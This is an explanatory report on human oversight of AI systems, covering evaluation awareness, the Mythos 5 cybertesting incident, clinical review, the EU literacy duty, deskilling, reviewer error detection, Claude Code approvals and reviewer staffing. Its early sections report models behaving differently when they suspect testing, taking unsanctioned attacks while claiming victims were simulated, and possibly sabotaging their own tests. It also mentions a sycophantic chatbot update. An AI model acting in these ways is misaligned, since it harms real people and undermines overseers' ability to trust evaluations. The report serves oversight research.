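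Evaluators also have to notice when a model suspects it is being tested, and decide what that suspicion means. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%, against 32% to 36% for its recent predecessors, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked the suspicion to a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, since a safety score is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

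*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working as OpenAI agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. Interpreting the results therefore takes a specialist who can work out what the model took the test to be about. Someone without that training might see the word "test" in a trace and discard the result.

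AISI's July incident shows how much skill investigating an incident can take. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) includes a close reading of one transcript and a review of the other eight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

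One recommendation is that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the trace mentions a simulation. To reach that conclusion, an investigator has to follow a cyberattack step by step, compare each excuse for the model's behaviour with the information the model had, and design an experiment to test it. AISI's Model Transparency and Situational Awareness teams, which produced *Loss of Oversight* (2026), recruit research scientists and research engineers.

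Domain knowledge matters in development too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) cast models as assistants inside a frontier AI company to test whether they would sabotage safety research. Whoever builds such a scenario has to know what a real laboratory's files, requests and deadlines look like, or the model may detect that it is a test.

Reading traces will probably not be enough for much longer. *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, lists five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest about itself. The AISI researchers conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. A team hired only for its skill at reading text would then have to learn to analyse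 a model's internals, or hire people who can.

### Clinicians at chatbot companies

Chatbot companies have brought in mental health professionals because some users talk to chatbots while suicidal, manic or delusional. Software engineers are not well equipped to judge those conversations, because a warm, agreeable reply can look excellent to them and still reinforce a delusion. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users.

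The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had contributed to the company's recent work on mental health. They wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, helped define good and bad answers, and rated the models' responses. OpenAI also employs a full-time psychiatrist and has an advisory council of eight experts on well-being. Anthropic has worked with the International Association for Suicide Prevention and with ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis helplines.

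OpenAI's clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from an updated GPT-5 and older models. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Those are large improvements, but how much the clinicians contributed is unclear, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI also chose the conversations and reported the scores itself. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which is unsurprising in psychiatry and limits how precise any such score can be. Because they rated only text, finding out whether fewer users came to harm would require data on what happened to people afterwards.

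Few of these clinicians are overseers in the Dagstuhl sense. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That is over a million people a week, far too many for 170 clinicians to follow. The clinicians contribute to training and tests, so a user in crisis depends on what the model learned from them and on automated detection. OpenAI does not have to follow the advisory council's advice.

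### The AI Act's literacy duty

EU law is much more general about expertise. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has applied to every provider and deployer of AI systems, whatever their size. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, softened this requirement. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must consider people's existing knowledge, the setting in which the system is used, and the people it affects. The amended article states explicitly that they do not have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

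EU lawmakers mainly argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and that it added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. Both arguments are reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. But an organisation can now apparently comply by offering suitable training, even if its staff learn little from it.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It suggests three stages of training: the basics of data and AI, then the systems the organisation uses and their risks, then material for particular roles. It also warns that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. The European Commission has collected more than 40 examples of literacy programmes at companies and public bodies. The stricter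 competence rule in Article 26(2) still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems.

### What training changes

A basic course in machine learning can help, but mainly people who already know the work. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave some participants a tutorial before they made decisions with a model's help. Participants who were good at the task relied less on the model where they could outperform it, provided the tutorial was interactive and dealt with that specific model. The tutorials made no difference to participants who were bad at the task. This makes sense, since people can know that a model makes mistakes and still be unable to spot them.

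Even after a longer course, overseers can miss AI errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases with help from ChatGPT, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with correct recommendations scored 85%. The study had no untrained group, so the training may well have helped, but the physicians were still far from reliable at catching ChatGPT's errors.

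Showing people an aid's failures seems more promising than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 participants supervise a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others heard only that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

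Training overseers with planted errors may have a narrow benefit. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, trained people on automation that was reliable, that overlooked faults, or that misdiagnosed them, and tested everyone a week later. People who had trained on automation that overlooked faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, apparently because they had learned to look out for only one kind of failure. The differences in trust between the groups also disappeared during the test. Organisations that use this training should therefore vary the errors and repeat the exercise, particularly after an update that changes how the system fails.

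### The ironies of automation

Training also has to counter forgetting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators with the tasks that could not be automated. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

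Both jobs need skills that the automation erodes. An operator who has only watched a process for years may take over as a near-beginner, at a time when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. Her knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. The plant depended on their experience, which their successors would lack. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

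Evidence from aviation supports much of this, but suggests that cognitive skills fade more than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automated systems turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. How well they had kept those skills seemed to depend on whether they actively followed the flight while the plane was flying on automation. The loss of cognitive skills is a concern for AI oversight, which is almost entirely cognitive work.

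### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate generally means better protection for patients. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

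Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied how doctors who are used to AI assistance perform without it. They reviewed 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

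The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* says the study measured something that matters to patients, but warns that it was a non-randomised comparison over short periods in one country. Differences between the patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some of the drop. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors.

Something besides the doctors' skill may have changed between the study's two periods. The total number of examinations, including AI-assisted ones, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier unassisted rate, although these tools usually raise detection.

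Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time for experts to lose an ability they built up over years. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched the screen less actively, a habit that might be much easier to reverse than a lost skill. The researchers, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, wrote that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, and suggested an effect on behaviour.

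No clear replication has settled the matter. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with AI. In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a prospective design and included doctors with different levels of experience, which suits the question better than looking back at records of experts alone. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* still listed the Polish study as the only direct evidence of clinical deskilling its search had found. This evidence justifies measuring doctors' unassisted performance, but it is too limited to predict how much skill they will lose.

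### Keeping expertise when AI does most of the work

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impractical. Experts cited by The Decoder similarly suggest regular practice without AI in medicine, along with training and performance checks.

Practising without AI on real patients can harm them, though. If AI finds adenomas that doctors miss, some patients seen on a day without it will go home with an adenoma it would have caught. Practising on recorded cases avoids this risk. A hospital could have its radiologists read old scans without the tool every month and compare their answers with the known diagnoses, which would keep them in practice and reveal any decline in their skills early. It would also take paid hours away from the waiting list, so it is the kind of programme that a hospital under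 pressure cuts first.

Newcomers are a harder problem because they have no existing skill to maintain. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. How people use AI while learning seems to matter a good deal, but a study of one short task is weak evidence about how skills develop over a career.

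AI developers face the same problem with their own evaluators. IAPS reports that Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested those models, which creates a risk that a misaligned model could sabotage its own tests. A slower risk is that new evaluators may not learn to spot broken tests. The people who can do this today mostly learned by building tests and reading transcripts themselves, but their successors may start out by reading Claude's summaries. Developers could still have new evaluators read some raw transcripts and build some tests by hand, although this would seem inefficient as long as nothing went wrong.

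## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer may have the authority to stop an AI system and the knowledge to recognise its failures, and still miss most of them. Researchers have measured how often this happens among radiologists, recruiters, bank staff and programmers. Such studies also need to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, because someone who rejects every output will catch every error.

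### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar, when operators had to tell faint aircraft from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI, for whom the "signal" is an inaccurate or unfair output. Rejecting a wrong output is a *hit*, accepting one is a *miss*, and rejecting a correct output is a *false alarm*.

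How often each of these happens depends on the overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her *decision threshold*, which is how suspicious an output has to look before she objects. Psychologists usually measure sensitivity as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Better information can raise d′, but a manager who dislikes delays will probably change only the threshold.

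Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and that rejecting a wrong output fixes it while rejecting a correct one spoils it. Two reviewers are equally able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (a d′ of about 2.5) but have different thresholds for rejecting an output.

| | Objects readily | Objects only when nearly sure |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 wrong outputs) | 16 | 9 |
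| Misses | 4 | 11 |
| False alarms (of 980 correct outputs) | 49 | 5 |
| Wrong results after review | 53 | 16 |

The first reviewer catches 80% of the errors but leaves the results worse than if nobody had checked. The second improves them but misses more than half of the errors. If a false alarm only means that a colleague takes a second look, the first reviewer is far more useful.

A reviewer who wants to minimise harm should object when the evidence is at least k times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is correct. Here k = (1 − p)/p × (harm from a false alarm ÷ harm from a miss), and p is the share of outputs that are wrong. If p is 2% and a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, k is 49. If p stays at 2% but a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, k falls to 1.

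An overseer's hit rate can be calculated only if there is an agreed standard for which outputs were wrong, and whether an output is unfair is often disputed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as unfair under a minimum set by the system's provider. But the gap is only one person, and the overseer or her supervisor may have to decide whether it reflects unfairness.

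### Why rare errors get through

The formula implies that a sensible reviewer demands stronger evidence as errors become rarer, and so misses a larger share of them. People do behave this way, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. WBUR (2011) reported an example from the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, based on his laboratory experiments. A typical searcher misses about four weapons when 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain one, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000.

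The drop can be much steeper at lower rates. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily catch more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Under majority voting, the miss rate rose as groups grew from one person to seven. If each of three reviewers is independently right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than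 p whenever p is below one half.

That result depends on the voting rule. If one objection were enough to trigger a second look, extra reviewers would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. They would still catch fewer errors than if their mistakes were independent, because people who see the same stream of mostly normal cases tend to make the same mistakes.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave people feedback on those, and varied the share that were cancerous. When that share was also 20%, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so the feedback mainly changed how readily they labelled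 a cell cancerous.

The researchers improved the trade-off by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaging nine answers per image, and correcting the averages for the group's tendency to guess too low. This cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Majority votes on yes-or-no answers, with the same feedback, missed 28%. The correction needs images with known answers, which an organisation overseeing a new AI system may not have.

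These studies tested image searches, which differ from reviewing a legal memo or code. Still, the prevalence effect gives a reason to expect that as AI systems improve, overseers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Automation bias, vigilance, alert fatigue and rational trust

Reviewers may approve bad outputs for at least three reasons other than automation bias, the usual explanation, and these reasons call for different remedies.

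*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two types of mistake caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, like a radiologist who reports a bleed because the software marked one. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the software did not prompt them. Automation bias shows when people do worse with bad advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this result in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. People also defer more when an output is harder to check.

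*Loss of vigilance* comes from watching for a long time while little happens. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by having people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They became noticeably worse at spotting the jumps within the first half hour. Because this decline doesn't come from relying on a machine's advice, warning reviewers about trusting machines would not help, though shorter shifts might.

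*Alert fatigue* develops when a system interrupts people too often for no good reason. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety warnings in hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. The main remedy is to send fewer and better alerts.

*Rational trust* is justified reliance on a system. If a system is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are easy to undo, careful checking may take more effort than it saves. A reviewer who trusts a system for this reason should still check more carefully when the stakes rise.

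As with the VioGén audit, an approval rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers can do so with experiments that vary the advice, the time on task or the number of needless alerts.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

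Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still got more than half of those cases wrong. Because the researchers invented the suggestions, the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI, but not how often a real tool would mislead them.

Making the advice optional does not seem to protect people either. In a study by Qazi and colleagues, physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, yet those who received planted errors named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

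### Whether people and AI do better together

Oversight is supposed to work because people and machines make different mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

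On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The losses came mainly from decision tasks, in which people choose between fixed options, and most oversight tasks are of this kind.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI alone by an average of 0.54. One of the pooled papers shows both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73%. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, which was worse than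 the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, oversight works best where the AI is weakest and becomes less useful as models become better than their reviewers. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fits this. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

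Overseers may still be useful despite these results. The pooled experiments mostly scored average accuracy, while an overseer may be there to prevent one catastrophic mistake in a thousand cases. The experiments also varied greatly, and many used students or online workers. Still, the popular remedies look weak, since neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answer made a significant difference on average.

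### When the AI's advice is discriminatory

People overseeing an unfair system have to notice the unfairness and want to correct it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the full experiment, which the EDPS cites.

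The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, they added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received money and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" one used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" one used neither.

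Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had the fair adviser and some had the generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had actually performed. The researchers told those with the generic adviser that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two advisers equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair adviser removed that preference but not their bias in favour of Germans. The generic adviser led them to discriminate against women and also shifted their choices against Italians.

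Participants hardly followed the advice, so automation bias is an unlikely explanation for this result. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about equally whichever adviser they had, and also when they had none.

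The reviewers ignored much of the AI's useful advice and still adopted some of its discrimination. A campaign against overreliance would probably have addressed neither problem. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Both requests are reasonable because the experiment, like many real hiring offices, gave participants no way to learn from their mistakes.

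### Approving what AI agents do

Overseeing an AI agent is a different problem, since the agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Anthropic designed Claude Code, its programming agent, to ask users for permission before acting unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

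Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a loose measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). Some stopped it because they already had the help they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. The data cannot show whether they were better at stopping dangerous actions.

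According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. To address this, Anthropic announced in August that Claude Code would by default use "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews actions and blocks risky ones.

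The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like lost vigilance or alert fatigue, but tiredness can explain only a small part of the failure, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. The testers may have learned from other software to click through permission boxes. They also had less to lose than a programmer working on her own company's database.

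The testers also added little to the classifier. They caught only six commands that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, despite the many interruptions.

This comparison calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product and the experiment's results leave out how often safe commands were blocked. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier and asks for more independent confirmation. He is particularly worried about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

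The effect of fewer approvals on oversight depends on what replaces them. Nobody is overseeing the agent if a user turns off permission checks and leaves, but a user who reviews the plan and monitors progress while a classifier screens routine commands is probably overseeing it better than before. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users something they can judge, although some of those rejections must have been matters of taste.

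Monitoring an agent without approving each action works only if the user can still stop it or undo the damage. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the agents' actions through its programming interface appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. It would make sense to require human approval mainly for those actions. Reviewers would then see fewer requests, and a larger share would warrant refusal. The prevalence effect suggests this would make reviewers more alert.

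Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment supports this position, though the company also benefits from it commercially. A better rule would require developers to show how many dangerous actions the whole oversight system, including the classifier, stops.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

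Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, draws a more radical conclusion from such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that many of them do harm.

1. Governments permit algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them. Some policies prohibit fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".
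2. These conditions protect the public only if the people involved can recognise bad advice and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that they cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and bring in biases of their own. Explanations and similar aids have not solved the problem.
4. The policies therefore fail to provide the protection they promise.
5. They still make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision.
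6. When the algorithm causes harm, that person becomes a moral crumple zone for the officials who adopted the system and the company that built it.

The third premise has held up well in the results with radiologists, recruiters and programmers. It is weaker as a claim about what people *can* do, because most experiments test people under conditions set by researchers or employers, often with little feedback. The results with bird photographs show that people who know a task well can improve on an AI system, at least when they are better at the task than the AI.

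The fifth premise has less direct evidence, because agencies rarely record whether they would have rejected an algorithm if they could not have promised human oversight. But it describes a real temptation. The EDPS similarly warns against adding a person to deflect accountability. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and apply safeguards accordingly.

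Green proposes moving from human oversight to *institutional oversight*, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved it. The agency would therefore have to prove that oversight works before a system is used, instead of critics having to prove afterwards that it fails, as they usually do now.

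### Can better design repair human review?

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail because their tools are bad. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. The design was similar to that of Qazi and colleagues, but all the physicians received planted errors, and one group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

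This is encouraging, and the interface would be easy to copy. But the other models did some of the checking, and they may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that all language models tend to make. A green light on a wrong answer may also make physicians trust that answer more.

Interfaces can help in other ways. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and its presentation during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that decisions on some tasks become more accurate when people must choose from options the system proposes. However, this limits the overseer's freedom, and a reviewer who must choose from those options cannot correct the system when it leaves out the right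 answer.

Another proposal is to redesign the job. Faas and colleagues draw on work-design research, which recommends work that is stimulating, lets people use and develop their skills, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing a task in advance so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of their experiments tried this, and the average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance.

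Financial incentives are less promising on their own. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had money at stake and still rejected advice that would have earned them more. A bonus doesn't help reviewers who don't know which of their decisions were mistakes. Feedback on cases with known answers may do more, as it did for the people labelling blood cells. But the organisation then has to decide how many extra false alarms it will accept.

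Green's critics can also point out that officials working without AI make mistakes and discriminate too. In the pooled experiments, people with AI did better on average than people without it, even though they were poor at overruling it. An algorithm with a mediocre overseer might therefore improve on the old procedure. That would be a good reason to adopt the algorithm, but the agency would have to justify the decision by how well the algorithm and overseer perform together, and could not rely on the overseer as a guarantee against error.

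These replies mostly concern how oversight could work in future, and Green's remedy would let an agency use any design it could show to work. A related proposal in The Parliament Magazine would make tests of human oversight mandatory under the AI Act. The article acknowledged successes, including British child welfare experts who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. But it also described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

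A reviewer's detection rate is hard to measure precisely when AI errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a trial with 1,000 cases contains about 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 16 of them has an observed detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. An agency could plant more errors to get a more precise figure, but the higher error rate would probably make the reviewer perform better than she does in ordinary work. To avoid that bias, the agency would need to run a long trial at a realistic error rate.

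## How many people oversight takes

An organisation that knows how many errors its reviewers catch can work out how many reviewers it needs. This simple calculation shows why hardly any organisation can afford to have people read everything a heavily used AI system produces.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system decides 20,000 expense claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Checking a decision takes three minutes. After breaks, meetings and training, a reviewer has six hours a day for checking, so she can check 120 decisions. She catches 60% of the errors in the decisions she checks. All these numbers are illustrative.

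The organisation could have people read every decision, a random 5% of them, or the cases that an automatic flag picks out as suspicious. Suppose the flag has a sensitivity of 80%, so it marks 160 of the 200 wrong decisions, and it also marks 5% of the 19,800 correct ones, or 990. Reviewers then receive 1,150 cases.

| Method | Reviewers needed | Errors caught, of 200 | Reviewers at ten times the volume | Errors caught, of 2,000 |
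|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 167 | 120 | 1,667 | 1,200 |
| Read a random 5% | 9 | 6 | 84 | 60 |
| Read what the flag marks | 10 | 96 | 96 | 960 |

Reviewing flagged cases takes one more reviewer than reviewing a random sample, and catches 16 times as many errors. The real gap could be wider, because about 14% of the flagged cases are wrong, and the prevalence effect suggests that reviewers are more alert when errors are common. Even so, 104 errors a day get through, 40 because they aren't flagged and 64 because reviewers overlook them. The example also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overturn by mistake.

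These figures are for reviewers on duty, so an organisation has to employ more people than that. Keeping ten reviewers on duty every day means filling 70 shifts a week, which takes 14 people working five shifts each, plus cover for holidays and illness.

The random sample is a poor way to catch errors, but it shows roughly how often the system is wrong, provided the organisation corrects for the errors its reviewers overlook. Without that correction, the organisation would report six errors in 1,000 cases when there were really ten.

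Reviewers also need to sample unflagged cases, because the errors the flag misses are all in those cases. Without that sampling, the 80% figure in the example is a guess. The example has 40 errors among 18,850 unflagged cases, so a reviewer reading them at random would find about one every six or seven working days, which few managers would want to pay for.

### What changes at ten times the volume

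If the system makes 200,000 decisions a day, every method needs about ten times as many reviewers to catch the same share of errors. If the organisation keeps its ten reviewers, they can read 1,200 of the 11,500 flagged cases and would catch about 100 of the 2,000 errors, or 5%. If their manager requires them to review every flagged case, they have about 19 seconds for each. Fictional oversight can start this way without anyone intending it, because the records would still list a human review for every flagged decision.

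A better flag helps only up to a point. Even a perfect one would mark 2,000 cases a day, enough work for 17 reviewers.

A more accurate AI system saves little work. If its error rate fell to 0.1% while the volume of decisions grew tenfold, it would still make 200 errors a day. The flag would mark 160 of those errors and 9,990 correct decisions, so reviewers would spend almost all their time on false alarms. The organisation would need 85 reviewers to catch the same 96 errors, assuming they still caught 60% of the flagged ones. They would probably catch fewer, because less than 2% of the cases they reviewed would be wrong.

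The same nine reviewers could still measure the error rate if the number of decisions grew from 20,000 to 200,000, because a random sample of 1,000 cases gives almost the same precision for both. Systemic oversight can therefore keep up with growth with far fewer extra staff than real-time oversight, which has to find the individual errors.

### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

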